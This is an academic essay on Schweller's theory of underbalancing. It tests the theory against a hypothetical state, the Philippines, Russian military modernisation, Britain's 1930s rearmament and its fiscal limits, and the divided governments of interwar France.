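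| Variable | What the observer finds | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | The government and the main opposition both expect an attack within five years and support the military plan, but disagree about how to pay for it | High |
| Elite cohesion | The parties take turns in office peacefully, and the ministries share their intelligence | High |
| Social cohesion | Both of the country's language groups pay their taxes, serve in the army and vote for national parties | High |
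| Government vulnerability | The coalition has a majority of three, and its smallest party will leave if taxes rise | High |

The first two rows suggest that Velmark is willing to balance, and the third suggests that its people would accept the sacrifices. The last row shows the obstacle. A tax bill would bring down the coalition, so the cabinet postpones both the bill and conscription until after the next election. An alliance costs little in its first year, so the cabinet signs one. Velmark therefore balances externally but not internally. If its own army is essential to stopping the neighbour, this counts as underbalancing, because the response is inefficient.

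Only the last row changes if an early election gives one party a majority of sixty and four years in office. The threat, the military plan and the mood of the country stay the same. The new government can survive losing a few votes on taxes, and voters will have time to forget the tax increase before the next election. The prediction changes to full balancing, with higher spending, conscription and the alliance.

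Suppose instead that this secure government disagrees about the threat, and half the cabinet believes the neighbour wants only fishing rights. Velmark could now raise the money but would probably not ask for it. It might not sign the alliance either, since ministers who see no danger would regard the treaty as a provocation. The two kinds of weakness should therefore lead to different behaviour. A state that is willing but unable will look for allies and cheap weapons, while one that is able but unwilling may do neither.

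The theory predicts the direction of a government's response but not its size. It does not specify whether the shaky coalition would spend 2.5 or 3 per cent of national income, or how small a majority makes a government vulnerable. It also allows two explanations of the coalition's behaviour. Ministers may have still believed in the full plan but lacked the votes for it, or, as the general causal chain suggests, the prospect of losing office may have persuaded them that a treaty was enough. Both explanations lead to the same policy, so only private papers could show which is right.

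### Parsimony and coding

With four variables and five causal paths, the theory is somewhat less parsimonious, meaning it needs more assumptions to explain events. A theory with many parts can fit almost any history, because some part will usually match. If each variable is either high or low, there are 16 possible combinations. Adding a middle value for each raises the number to 81. Schweller's main cases cover five countries, with France appearing in more than one period, so most of the combinations have no case to test them.

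A defender could reply that the four variables express one idea: states balance well when they act as a unit. The causal paths then describe different ways of failing to do so. Structural realism is simpler, but its simplicity is of limited use in explaining which states will respond and how quickly. I find this reply fairly convincing, but no real state is perfectly united. If any weakness in any variable counts, nearly every late or inadequate response will seem to confirm the theory. To avoid this, the theory needs to predict that more divided states balance noticeably worse.

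Coding is a more serious problem, because a scholar has to decide whether a country is high or low on each variable, and the evidence often points both ways. In the early Cold War, most American leaders agreed that they should contain the Soviet Union but fought over tactics. Senator Robert Taft voted against the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, and in 1951 he opposed President Harry Truman's plan to send more army divisions to Europe, preferring to rely on air and sea power. Schweller's definition of consensus covers both the problem and the remedy. Since American leaders largely agreed only on the problem, it is unclear whether to code consensus as high, low or somewhere in between.

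It is easy to judge elite consensus by the outcome. Because the United States did balance, Taft's opposition now seems like a dispute over details. If Truman had kept the troops at home, historians could have cited the same speeches as proof that American elites were hopelessly split. The same problem arises in Velmark on a small scale. Its parties agree on the army they want but disagree about who should pay for it. The table codes consensus as high, but a stricter observer might reasonably treat the funding dispute as a disagreement about the remedy and code it lower.

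The same problem appears when the theory is applied. Sok studied the Philippines under Rodrigo Duterte, president from 2016 to 2022, who first moved closer to China and later repaired the country's alliance with the United States. To assess social cohesion, Sok relied largely on opinion polls about China. In a 2018 survey, 84 per cent of respondents opposed the government's inaction against Chinese aggression at sea. In a 2019 survey, 78 per cent thought relations with the United States more important than relations with China. Social cohesion means that people trust their institutions and one another. The polls show only that Filipinos agreed about China, and people who are bitterly divided over land, religion or crime can still dislike the same foreign power.

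The study's measures of elite cohesion and elite consensus also overlap. Sok judged elite cohesion by whether politicians shared a view of the Chinese threat and the American alliance, and elite consensus by whether the key policymakers agreed to strengthen that alliance. If both variables are based on almost the same statements, they are not independent evidence. In Sok's reading, an insecure government that cannot mobilise its own country is also more likely to seek allies, so high vulnerability can lead a weak state towards external balancing. This fits Velmark's first cabinet, but it means that high vulnerability predicts both too little arming and more alliance-making. Sok concludes that government vulnerability and social cohesion mattered most in the Philippines. Given how Sok measured social cohesion, the finding about it may really be about public opinion.

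Defenders of the theory can fix much of this by setting their coding rules before they look at the outcome. They could code agreement on the threat, the broad strategy and the tactics separately, and count only the first two as consensus. By that rule, the early Cold War United States would score high on the threat and fairly high on strategy, while Taft's views on army divisions in Europe would count mostly as a dispute over tactics. They could measure social cohesion from tax compliance, desertion and support for separatist parties, not from opinions about the foreign threat. They could also have different people code the domestic conditions and the response, so that knowing one does not bias the coding of the other. Comparing one country across time would help too, since much about it stays the same while its politics change. Schweller's comparison of two periods in pre-1914 France is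 a good design for this reason.

### From state capacity to military power

A government that can raise money may still fail to turn it into a useful army. Borges, Smith and Eslami (2025), in *State capacity, military modernisation, and balancing*, criticise other neoclassical realists for treating this step as almost automatic. They define state capacity as a government's ability to collect taxes, mobilise resources and carry out decisions that powerful interest groups oppose. They argue that greater capacity may lead to balancing only under three conditions. First, a shock, usually a war, must expose the weakness of the armed forces. Second, leaders must reassess what those forces need. Third, after modernising the forces, they must test the new weapons in a smaller conflict before using them against the main threat.

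Their example is Russia. Tax revenue rose from 9.2 per cent of national income in 1998 to 24.5 per cent in 2006, and the central government gained power over the regions. But the armed forces remained in poor condition. In August 2008 Russia beat Georgia in five days, mostly by weight of numbers. Its communications were so bad that officers used civilian mobile phones. Defence minister Anatoly Serdyukov admitted afterwards that only 10 per cent of the army's equipment was modern. He announced sweeping reforms that October, and a 20 trillion rouble programme followed at the end of 2010 to raise the modern share to 70 per cent by 2020. The official figure reached 67 per cent by the end of 2019. Russian forces tried out some of the new equipment in Crimea in 2014 and much more of it in Syria, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

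The delay between higher revenue and better forces is the most useful part of this account, because a scholar who coded only Russia's ability to extract resources would have expected an earlier recovery. Whether the shock made the difference is less certain. Russia had already tried to modernise, starting armaments programmes in 2000 and 2006 and trying to replace conscripts with professional soldiers from 2003 to 2007. All three efforts failed or fell well short. So before 2008 Russia may have lacked competent administration more than the will to reform, in which case its state capacity was lower than its tax receipts suggest.

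Borges and colleagues also treat the invasion of Ukraine as balancing against the West, relying partly on Vladimir Putin's justification for the war. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of underbalancing they take from Schweller, which requires a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor. Russian leaders may have feared NATO's expansion, but that fear does not make NATO an aggressor. Readers can reject this part of the argument and still accept what the case shows about modernisation, because that concerns how Russia built its forces, not why it used them.

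The conditions fit the 1930s less well. Borges and colleagues suggest that Britain balanced decisively, by going to war, only after the invasion of Poland in September 1939. But Britain had been rearming for years by then, and it had guaranteed Poland and announced conscription that spring. The occupation of Prague in March is a better candidate for the shock. Britain also did not test its new fighters in a smaller war first, as Germany did in Spain, so battle-testing cannot be a general requirement. Borges and colleagues present the Russian case as a plausibility probe, meaning an illustration that a theory is worth testing, and they knowingly give up parsimony for a closer fit to one case. Adding three conditions makes the theory even more complicated for anyone who already thinks Schweller's version is too complex.

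Still, Schweller's idea of ability needs something like this extra step. If Velmark's secure new government passed its tax tomorrow, the treasury would have the money within a year. The country would still need factories, trained officers and a sensible idea of what to buy, and its neighbour could prepare in the meantime.

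## Fiscal limits and fear of unrest: Britain in the 1930s

British ministers in the 1930s worried more about what spending on arms would do to the country than about finding the money. They believed that Britain could beat Germany only in a long war, which would require healthy trade and ample gold reserves, and that rearming too fast would damage trade and drain the reserves. Schweller thinks they were also protecting the social order, and treats interwar Britain as a case of leaders choosing domestic stability over security against foreign threats. The economic and social explanations are hard to separate because the same ministers had both fears and sometimes expressed them in the same letter.

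### From the Ten Year Rule to the Defence Loans Act

The First World War raised Britain's government debt from about 25 per cent of national income to about 135 per cent. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*, interest on the debt cost more than £300 million a year for most of the 1920s, compared with about £20 million in 1913. David Lloyd George, then prime minister, told the Commons in August 1919 that the government had to pay interest and pensions and should not cut education, so the large savings had to come from armaments. That month the government adopted the Ten Year Rule, a planning assumption that there would be no major war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, as chancellor of the exchequer, persuaded defence planners to restart the ten years every day. Churchill, who later championed rearmament, had also warned Baldwin that without more defence cuts the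 socialists might win the next election. Electoral worries were therefore holding down military budgets well before Hitler took office.

The cabinet dropped the Ten Year Rule in March 1932, after Japan had invaded Manchuria and attacked Shanghai. But it warned the armed services not to spend without regard to the economic crisis, and their budgets grew only slightly over the next two years. In March 1935 the government announced general rearmament in a white paper that gave no figures. Late that year the cabinet settled on a programme of £1,075 million for 1936 to 1940. By February 1937 it expected to spend at least £1,500 million over five years, and the Defence Loans Act of that year allowed the government to borrow £400 million of the total.

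The British figures below come from Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills, in *Rearmament to the Rescue?* (2013). Each share is the year's total defence spending, from their quarterly series in 1938 prices, divided by that year's real GDP. The German figures are the historian Berenice Carroll's estimates, from *Design for Total War* (1968), and are rounded shares of gross national product.

| Year | British defence spending (£ million, 1938 prices) | Share of British GDP (%) | German military spending, share of GNP (%) |
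|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 111 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 1933 | 115 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1934 | 124 | 2.9 | 6 |
| 1935 | 139 | 3.1 | 8 |
| 1936 | 178 | 3.8 | 13 |
| 1937 | 233 | 4.8 | 13 |
| 1938 | 328 | 6.6 | 17 |

Other estimates differ somewhat. Engelsberg Ideas gives 7.7 per cent for the financial year 1938–39, which includes the first three months of 1939. *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (Tinline, 2026) gives 2.5 per cent of national product for 1935 and 3.8 per cent for 1937. The German totals are even less certain, because the regime hid part of its spending by paying arms firms with bills drawn on a dummy company.

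The gap is too wide for these differences to matter much. By this measure, Britain's effort in 1938 roughly matched Germany's in 1934. The comparison is a little unfair to Britain, which already had a large navy and a working air force in 1933, while Germany started with an army of 100,000 men and could not legally own tanks or military aircraft. That explains why Germany spent so much at first, but not why Britain's share rose by just one percentage point between 1932 and 1936.

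### The fourth arm of defence

The Treasury's argument for restraint started with the shortage of factory capacity and skilled workers. Britain had plenty of unemployed miners and cotton workers in the mid-1930s but few unemployed toolmakers. If the Air Ministry doubled its orders, engineering firms would have to take men and machines away from export work such as locomotives or textile machinery, so exports would fall. Imports would also rise, because aircraft, guns and shells needed foreign ores, oil, rubber and machine tools. Britain still had to import much of its food. It would therefore have to cover a growing trade deficit by selling gold and foreign investments.

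Britain would need those same reserves in a war, when its factories would export little and its armed forces would need even more imports. It could not count on American credit, because the Johnson Act of 1934 barred Americans from lending to governments that had defaulted on their war debts to the United States, as Britain did that year. Britain would have to pay in gold or dollars, and would struggle to keep fighting once these ran out.

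Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose Britain has reserves of 800 and expects a war to drain 200 a year, which gives it enough for four years of fighting. If three years of faster rearmament cost 100 a year in lost exports and extra imports, Britain enters the war with 500, enough for two and a half years. The extra weapons are worth having only if they prevent the war, shorten it by at least a year and a half, or save Britain from defeat at the start.

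Sir Thomas Inskip, who became minister for the co-ordination of defence in 1936, called economic stability "a fourth arm of defence" beside the navy, army and air force. As Peden explains in *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities*, Inskip thought the prospect of a long war might deter Germany, since many people believed the British blockade had decided the last one. The government made much the same case publicly in the Commons on 7 March 1938, arguing that wars are "won with the reserves of resources and credit" (Hansard, 1938). It also warned that industry might never recover its customers' goodwill if it gave up its normal trade.

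The war proved the Treasury partly right. By the end of 1940 Britain had almost run out of gold and dollars, and it kept receiving American supplies only because the Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 let the United States provide them without immediate payment. But the Treasury's argument depended on France surviving the opening campaign, and the policy that saved gold also limited the army Britain could send to help France.

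The argument was also weak on its own terms. Peden notes that from the spring of 1938 investors were moving their money out of Britain to safer places. Fear of war caused that part of the drain, not rearmament imports, so Britain might have lost less gold this way if it had looked better armed, though nobody can say how much less.

### Inskip's order of priorities

By the summer of 1937, new and more complex weapons were pushing the cost of the services' plans beyond what the Treasury thought the country could afford. At the end of June the cabinet asked Inskip to review the plans. He had no department of his own and relied on a panel of senior officials, including Edward Bridges, who ran the Treasury's defence spending division. The three chiefs of staff normally reported to ministers as a committee, but for this review each gave evidence about his own service, so in effect they competed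 for shares of a fixed sum.

Inskip's *Defence Expenditure in Future Years* (1937), which went to the cabinet in December, gave first priority to protecting the United Kingdom from air attack and keeping its trade routes safe, and second priority to defending the empire. Britain was to provide for helping defend the territory of any allies only after meeting these needs. The army would therefore not have the reserves of equipment and ammunition to fight on the continent at the start of a war. Inskip admitted that if Germany threatened to overrun France, Britain might have to improvise an army, and that people would then blame the government for failing to foresee something so obvious. The cabinet approved the report with some reservations on 22 December, according to the UK Cabinet's *Further Report by the Minister for Co-ordination of Defence*.

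There were good strategic reasons for most of this ranking. Ministers feared an early air attack on London, and Britain would starve if it lost control of the sea. Sir Ernle Chatfield, the first sea lord and chairman of the chiefs of staff, said in November that Britain could not afford the army the War Office wanted as well as the necessary navy and air force. Two days later the chiefs of staff predicted that the German army would probably be too weak to attack the French and Belgian frontier defences before 1939 or 1940. If they were right, Britain could delay building up its army for about two years.

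The War Office stayed within Inskip's financial limits but reversed his priorities, cutting its anti-aircraft units by more than the expeditionary force. Lord Gort, the head of the army, persuaded ministers that field guns mattered too, because foreign artillery could outrange the existing British guns and the army would need new ones even to defend Egypt against Italy. In March 1938 Bridges complained that the War Office was still "clinging to an army capable of fighting in the Continental role." Here low cohesion among ministries, which Schweller expects to weaken a state's response, softened the effects of a policy that neglected Britain's allies.

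Events soon overturned the policy. Germany annexed Austria a month after Inskip's second report, and the cabinet then dropped the rule that rearmament must not disturb normal trade. Defence spending rose by about half in the next financial year. The loss of the Czech army at Munich led France to demand more British troops, and in February 1939 Chamberlain reluctantly agreed to equip the regular army's expeditionary force for a continental war. On 28 March he doubled the Territorial Army, the part-time reserve, from 13 to 26 divisions.

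Inskip's choice served home defence well but the coalition against Germany badly. The modern fighters and radar stations that Britain added in the year after Munich saved the country in 1940. Peden, who is fairly sympathetic to Inskip, grants that the lack of an effective army weakened British diplomacy in 1938 and 1939 and discouraged possible allies. The way Britain balanced internally therefore made external balancing harder.

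### Stability at home before security abroad

In Schweller's account, this lopsided programme was a deliberate half measure. British leaders refused to risk internal stability for external security, so they strengthened the air force and anti-aircraft defences enough to limit bombing and avoided the larger effort that would have strained the country. Voters who had lived through the Depression wanted social spending and would not accept much more for the military. Even after leaders came to agree that Germany was a threat, they split over strategy. One group favoured an active form of appeasement, and the other supported Churchill's call for a grand alliance with France and the Soviet Union. (Many Conservatives also disliked the Soviet Union on ideological grounds.)

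There is good evidence that ministers considered security and social peace together. In March 1936 the cabinet formally agreed to carry out rearmament "without restriction on social services". *When states appease* (Trubowitz and Harris 2014) cites Peden's earlier work on the Treasury for this decision. In April 1937 Chamberlain, then chancellor, wrote to one of his sisters that rising prices and resentment of arms profits could set off a run of strikes, followed by higher wages, lost exports, a slump and the defeat of the government. This chain of events included both the loss of exports that worried the Treasury and the domestic instability that concerns Schweller.

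To head off the resentment, Chamberlain's budget that month proposed a National Defence Contribution, a special levy on the growth of business profits. The stock market fell, businessmen and Conservative members of parliament protested, and within weeks the government replaced the levy with a simple 5 per cent tax on profits. Workers might strike if they thought that others were getting rich from rearmament, but business had blocked the tax that Chamberlain designed to prevent that. This is a clear case of the politics of extraction, although the opposition came from the government's own supporters.

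Churchill wanted to accept the disruption. In July 1936 he suggested giving up to 30 per cent of industrial capacity to arms under a proclaimed state of "emergency preparations", and he pressed for a ministry of supply with compulsory powers. Chamberlain wrote later that year that following "Winston's advice" would injure British trade for generations, destroy business confidence and "cripple the revenue." Tinline shows that many on the left also feared rearmament's effects at home. At Labour's 1936 conference Hugh Dalton argued for pressing ahead, but the party leader, Clement Attlee, warned that militarism could bring fascism to Britain itself. Chamberlain, who feared for trade, and those on the left who feared for liberty therefore both had reason to put off the state control that rapid rearmament would require.

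But Britain fits Schweller's four variables less neatly than this suggests. The government was not vulnerable in any ordinary sense. It won more than 420 of the 615 seats in the Commons in November 1935, eight months after announcing rearmament, and no revolution was in prospect. British society was also less fragmented than that of France, or of Argentina in the 1860s. Britons paid their taxes, and most of the young men subject to conscription complied when the government introduced it in 1939. An observer who defined government vulnerability as the likelihood of losing power would code Britain's as low and predict a stronger response than Britain made.

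The claim that elites were divided is also open to doubt. Trubowitz and Harris think Schweller and others overstate the political class's disunity over appeasement. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of rearmament, describes appeasement as the product of a national attitude and says neither Baldwin nor Chamberlain duped or bullied the cabinet, parliament or the country into it. Gibbs also found that ministers and the chiefs of staff held very similar views on grand strategy, especially under Chamberlain. Churchill was outspoken, but he held no office and had only a small following in parliament before 1939.

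It seems that most of the people in power agreed on a strategy that was too weak. They wanted to defend the home islands, protect trade, avoid a large army and seek a settlement with Germany. Schweller is right that agreement about the threat was not enough, but through 1937 and most of 1938 the main obstacle to stronger balancing was the agreed strategy. The quarrel between Chamberlain and Churchill mattered more for a Soviet alliance than for the pace of rearmament, on which Churchill lost.

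### Votes, housing and the 1935 election

Trubowitz and Harris argue, roughly, that even a secure government may be preoccupied with avoiding anything that would make it insecure. They expect a leader to favour appeasement when cross-pressured, meaning that a foreign danger calls for more spending on security while the leader's party and voters want the resources at home. Appeasement then offers a way to reduce the danger without the full increase in security spending. Unlike neoclassical realists, they treat domestic and foreign pressures as equal and independent causes. In their account, domestic politics both distorts the response to a threat and helps decide what leaders want.

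Chamberlain fits the model well. He had made his name as a domestic reformer, and his party needed working-class votes. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 had tripled the electorate, and small changes in support could now swing many seats. The Conservatives won 344 seats with 38.5 per cent of the vote in 1922, but the next year they won 38 per cent, took only 258 seats and lost their majority. They concluded from that defeat and another in 1929 that they could not neglect social conditions. House-building was popular and was leading the economic recovery, but it competed with new arms factories and airfields for building workers.

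Conservative leaders believed that rearmament lost votes. In October 1933 Labour captured the safe Conservative seat of East Fulham after its candidate accused the government of preparing for war, although housing and unemployment also played a part. During the 1935 election campaign Baldwin promised "no great armaments." A year later he told the Commons that nothing would have made defeat more certain than calling an election after East Fulham and campaigning for rearmament.

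He may have been wrong. In the Peace Ballot of 1934–35, an unofficial poll of more than eleven million people, huge majorities supported disarmament by international agreement. But about 6.8 million also supported using military force if necessary to stop an aggressor, while about 2.4 million opposed it. This was support for collective action through the League of Nations, not a mandate for a larger British army, but it does not suggest that the public rejected force. Nor does the 1935 election result, since the government kept a very large majority after announcing rearmament.

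Ministers never asked voters to make real sacrifices, so nobody knows how voters would have responded. Public opinion may therefore have constrained policy mainly through leaders' beliefs about it. This slightly favours Trubowitz and Harris's argument, which depends on the incentives leaders perceived, over Schweller's picture of a public unwilling to accept the sacrifices. It also makes Trubowitz and Harris's argument harder to test, because almost any caution by an elected politician can look like fear of the voters. Ministers would also have been cautious if, as Ripsman and Levy argue, they were delaying for strategic reasons.

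Trubowitz and Harris make a better argument about timing. They point out that Schweller's British case ends in March 1939, when Germany occupied Prague and the threat became impossible to play down. Yet Chamberlain kept seeking a settlement until the war began, which they attribute to domestic incentives to avoid war. By that summer, however, much of the public and of his own party wanted a firmer line, so electoral calculation should have pushed him towards resistance. His continued efforts seem to owe at least as much to personal conviction.

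### Was the limit economic?

The phrase "fiscal limit" covers several constraints, of which the limit on borrowing was the weakest. Public debt stood at nearly 180 per cent of GDP in 1933, so caution was understandable, but interest rates were very low after Britain left the gold standard in 1931. In a discussion paper, Crafts and Mills conclude that the government could have borrowed to spend more in the later 1930s, and that the resulting gain to public finances would have covered the interest. According to Engelsberg Ideas, the Treasury worried less about interest than about labour and factory space.

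Britain also had some room to raise taxes. The standard rate of income tax was 20 per cent at the start of the decade, 27.5 per cent in the 1938 budget and 35 per cent after the first war budget. The country bore the 35 per cent rate in wartime. Peacetime voters might have been less willing to accept it, and a sharp rise in 1936 could have slowed the recovery. These are reasons for not wanting to tax more, but they do not show that Britain was unable to.

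The argument about labour and factories was stronger, and economists can partly test it with the multiplier, the change in GDP divided by the change in government spending. If the economy had many idle workers and machines that could make weapons, arms spending would raise GDP by at least as much as the government spent. Otherwise, arms would displace other production. In an older study, Mark Thomas estimated the multiplier at about 1.6. On that estimate, the £204 million rise in yearly defence spending between 1934 and 1938 added £326 million to GDP, or 6.5 per cent, and created more than a million jobs.

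Crafts and Mills thought Thomas's method assumed away any displacement, so they looked instead at how GDP responded to news about defence plans. They used a series from *UK Defence News, 1920-1938* (Crafts 2012), which drew on *The Economist* to estimate, quarter by quarter, how much each piece of news changed expected defence spending over the next five years. The largest item was the announcement of early 1937, worth £393 million. Allowing for exports, taxes, interest rates and unemployment, they estimated a multiplier of between 0.3 and 0.8.

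The difference matters for the Treasury's case. Private spending, including net exports, changes by the multiplier minus one, times the change in government spending:

change in private spending = (*m* − 1) × £204 million.

With Thomas's multiplier of 1.6, private spending rises by about £122 million. With the newer estimates of 0.8 and 0.3, it falls by about £41 million and £143 million respectively. On the newer estimates, then, the Treasury was right that rearmament took resources from the rest of the economy, even with unemployment between 8 and 12 per cent. But at 0.8, four-fifths of the extra defence spending becomes extra output, worth about 3.3 per cent of GDP in 1938. Crafts and Mills also allow for a larger effect, up to about 5 per cent, if firms invested heavily because they expected future orders. Their results do not show whether arms displaced the exports that Treasury officials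 worried about, or consumption or house-building instead.

The range is wide because there were only a few big announcements, they came close together, and readers of *The Economist* had to guess at the government's plans. Crafts and Mills reran their estimates without the years after 1934 and still found a multiplier below one, which makes the general result more convincing than any particular figure.

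The Treasury's strongest argument concerned the trade balance and the gold reserve. Even John Maynard Keynes, the economist most associated with deficit spending, saw the balance of payments as the central difficulty, though he disliked the government's caution and complained in March 1938 that "we just rearm a little more, grovel a little more." Peden adds that Germany had growing trouble with its foreign payments despite controls over trade, capital, labour and consumption that peacetime Britain would not have tolerated. Peden concludes that Treasury estimates of what Britain could afford may not have been far wrong, given the economic controls available and the political decision to protect social services.

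A government can ease pressure on the trade balance by licensing imports, restricting the export of capital, steering investment towards arms and agreeing with unions to let less skilled workers do skilled jobs. Britain did all of this during the war, but ministers rejected most of it in 1936 because they thought it would damage confidence, liberty and relations with labour. The balance of payments set an economic limit on rearmament, but how strict that limit was depended on how much control the cabinet was willing to impose.

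Events after March 1938 support this reading. Once ministers let rearmament disturb trade, defence spending rose by roughly half in a year. Real GDP still grew by about 3 per cent in 1938, although unemployment also rose. The Council on Geostrategy, a British research organisation, similarly concludes that implicit fiscal rules gave way as the threat grew. Britain could spend a good deal more than the Treasury had allowed in 1937, but by the summer of 1939 it was reaching a harder limit, and the economic strain was bad enough that the government was considering almost wartime powers over private investment.

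Starting rearmament earlier would have helped most by giving Britain more factories. British aircraft production in the first half of 1939 was nearly four times the level of a year before, and the workforce in aircraft factories doubled in the year to June. Much of that growth relied on plants that firms began building from about 1936. Peden argues that in the time available Britain could have produced more for the army only by producing less for the air force, which is probably true for 1938. But a cabinet willing to borrow and impose controls in 1935 or 1936 would have had more time and, by 1938, more factories. It would also have had less gold, and would have had to persuade businessmen and trade unions to accept in peacetime the measures they later accepted in war.

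## Divided elites and weak governments: France before each world war

The British cabinet had a large majority and chose to rearm slowly, whereas French cabinets in the same years often wanted to do more than they had the votes, credit or industrial capacity to do. France is therefore a better test of divided elites and insecure governments, the parts of Schweller's theory that fit Britain badly. Schweller also codes France as divided from 1877 to 1898, more cohesive from 1898 to 1913, and divided again between the wars, so we can compare the same country across periods.

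### Fourteen cabinets in under seven years

France had fourteen cabinets under eight premiers from 31 January 1933, the day after Hitler became chancellor, to the declaration of war in September 1939. The first thirteen lasted less than five months on average, and Fernand Bouisson's lasted under a week in June 1935. Schweller counts thirty-five changes of prime minister and another twenty-four changes of ministry, which must cover the whole interwar period. The first figure is about right, since the premiership changed hands thirty-four times from Georges Clemenceau's resignation in January 1920 to Philippe Pétain's appointment in June 1940.

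Cabinets fell easily because no president had dissolved the Chamber of Deputies since 1877, so deputies could bring down a government without risking an early election. The centrist Radical party usually held the balance. It won the elections of 1932 and 1936 in alliance with the Socialists, then quarrelled with them over money and moved to the right, so a Chamber elected with a left-wing majority ended up supporting conservative policies.

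Some German moves caught France with a weak government or none. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, Albert Sarraut headed a caretaker cabinet seven weeks before an election. According to *France in the Age of Total War* (Porch, 2022), the finance ministry feared that a crisis would set off a run on the franc, and Gamelin told ministers that a military response would require total mobilisation. The army staff had put German strength at 295,000 men by counting Nazi paramilitaries, police and labour corps as soldiers. Camille Chautemps resigned as premier on 10 March 1938, and German troops crossed into Austria on the 12th, a day before Léon Blum formed the next government.

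A more secure government might have done no more on either occasion. Porch sees no political or popular support for a military response in 1936, and French leaders did not want to fight without Britain. The number of cabinets also exaggerates the turnover in defence, because ministers often moved from one government to the next. Édouard Daladier ran the war ministry from June 1936 to May 1940. Responsibility for finance, by contrast, changed hands five times between June 1937 and November 1938, and this kind of turnover hurt French rearmament most.

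Street conflict made governments even less secure. On 6 February 1934 right-wing leagues and war veterans tried to reach the Chamber, and fifteen people died in the fighting with police. Daladier, then premier, had just won a vote of confidence but resigned the next day. The left saw the riot as an attempted fascist coup, and Socialists, Radicals and Communists formed the Popular Front, which won the election of May 1936. Nearly two million workers then went on strike, many of them occupying their factories, and won higher pay, paid holidays and a forty-hour week. This alarmed employers and investors, whose money Blum, the new premier, needed to rearm.

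Blum also feared that the country's divisions could turn violent. When civil war broke out in Spain in July 1936, he refused to intervene openly, partly because he thought intervention might lead to a military coup or even civil war in France. Porch describes the result as a compromise that helped nobody. Blum let associates smuggle arms to the Spanish Republic, too few to affect the war but enough to enrage the French right when the news leaked. Blum's fear of unrest at home is fairly direct evidence for Schweller's claim that insecure governments avoid foreign commitments, though British opposition to intervention pushed him the same way.

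### Three views of Hitler

Schweller sorts French foreign-policy elites into three camps. The optimists thought Hitler was only grandstanding. The realists believed only the threat of war would stop him. The pessimists also saw him as a threat, but were willing to let Germany have Eastern Europe in the hope of keeping peace in the west.

André François-Poncet, the ambassador in Berlin, sounded like an optimist when he argued through 1936 that Hitler merely wanted other countries to recognise Germany as a great power. By 1938 few optimists remained, and the main dispute was between realists such as Paul Reynaud and pessimists such as Georges Bonnet. Both men sat in Daladier's cabinet during the Munich crisis, Bonnet as foreign minister. Gamelin later admitted that he and Daladier had been reluctant to share intelligence with a cabinet that included Bonnet, who was known for leaking. French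 ministers therefore decided on peace or war without all having the same information.

Schweller concludes that France was "politically incapable of choosing sides" and ended up mixing balancing, buck-passing, bandwagoning and appeasement. France had military alliances with Poland and Czechoslovakia. It also had a pact with the Soviet Union, which much of the French right opposed, but it never made firm military arrangements with Moscow. In 1935 Pierre Laval, as foreign minister and then premier, courted Mussolini so eagerly that he alienated Britain.

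It is less clear that the factions caused the incoherence. The historian Klaus-Jürgen Müller, whom Porch quotes, found no fundamental disagreement between French soldiers and politicians about the principles of security policy. They broadly agreed on a fortified eastern frontier, foreign alliances and conscription. But an army that planned to wait behind fortifications could do little to help an ally on the far side of Germany. Müller judged French strategy consistent on its own terms but "wholly inconsistent" with the alliances. If he is right, part of the problem was that French leaders agreed on incompatible policies, and a more united elite might have kept them all.

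Trade policy is a better example of the harm division did. Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia could pay for French weapons only with grain, timber and oil. France gave preference to produce from its colonies, and the agriculture ministry repeatedly blocked concessions to the Danubian countries. The foreign, agriculture and finance ministries disagreed, and no cabinet lasted long enough to overrule them. Germany paid for these countries' goods in arms and made them dependent on its market. Even a stronger French government would have struggled to supply them, however, since from 1936 France needed nearly all its weapons for itself.

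### The 14 billion francs and the flight of capital

The largest arms programme France had adopted since the First World War came from one of its most embattled governments. On 7 September 1936, three months after the strikes, Blum's cabinet approved 14 billion francs of army spending over four years. Theatrum Belli's *Réarmement 1936-1938, l’effort de défense des gouvernements de Front Populaire* explains that Gamelin had asked for 9 billion, which Daladier thought too little. The general staff's estimate left out the needs of the weapons directorates, which reported to the minister, not the chief of staff. Chemins de mémoire, a French government history site, says the programme exceeded the staff's request by 40 per cent, but 14 billion is 56 per cent more than 9 billion. With warships and aircraft, the whole effort came to about 40 billion francs.

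Parliament did little to stop rearmament under Blum. The Communists supported him without joining the cabinet and voted for every military budget. The right abstained, officially to avoid looking like warmongers, but according to Theatrum Belli the real reason was that its deputies would not vote for Blum. In 1937 the Chamber approved a national defence loan by 402 votes to 32. A theory that hostile votes were the obstacle to rearmament would predict much more opposition.

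The money market was the obstacle to Blum's rearmament. He feared that new taxes on consumption would make rearmament unpopular, so he borrowed. But France still tied the franc to gold at the rate set in 1928, and savers could see that large deficits might force the government to lower it. A saver who turned 100,000 francs into gold before the franc lost 30 per cent of its value could buy back about 143,000 francs afterwards. If the franc held, the saver lost only the cost of the transaction. Many owners of capital opposed Blum politically, but even those who did not moved money out of France because the possible gain far exceeded the possible loss.

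The outflow of gold made rearmament harder. The Bank of France had to keep credit tight to slow it, and Porch reports interest rates of 9 to 12 per cent, which discouraged firms from investing. French machine tools were already twenty years old on average, compared with seven years in Germany. The government finally devalued the franc on 26 September 1936, less than three weeks after it had approved the arms programme. *Did Impending War in Europe Help Destroy the Gold Bloc in 1936?*, an economics working paper, argues that the two decisions were linked because France could not both rearm and stay on gold. The timing supports this argument, though the wage increases of June had also raised French costs, and gold had been leaving since the spring.

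Devaluation did not bring the money back, since savers expected prices to rise and the franc to fall again. In February 1937 Blum announced a "pause" in social reform to reassure them. The defence loan that March let lenders take their interest in francs, pounds or dollars, which protected them if the franc fell. Subscribers bought the first 5 billion francs in a single day and another 3 billion on 16 March, the day police killed at least five left-wing demonstrators at Clichy, outside Paris. Even in a bitterly divided country, the French would lend for rearmament if they did not have to rely on the franc keeping its value.

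Capital soon began to leave again, and in June 1937 Blum resigned after the Senate refused him the emergency powers he wanted to stop the outflow. His successor, Chautemps, appointed Bonnet finance minister, and they cut defence spending to balance the budget. Porch finds that the cuts delayed some weapons and aircraft into 1939. When Blum returned in March 1938, he proposed to organise the whole economy around rearmament, with a tax on capital and controls on moving money abroad. The Senate rejected the plan, and his government fell after less than a month.

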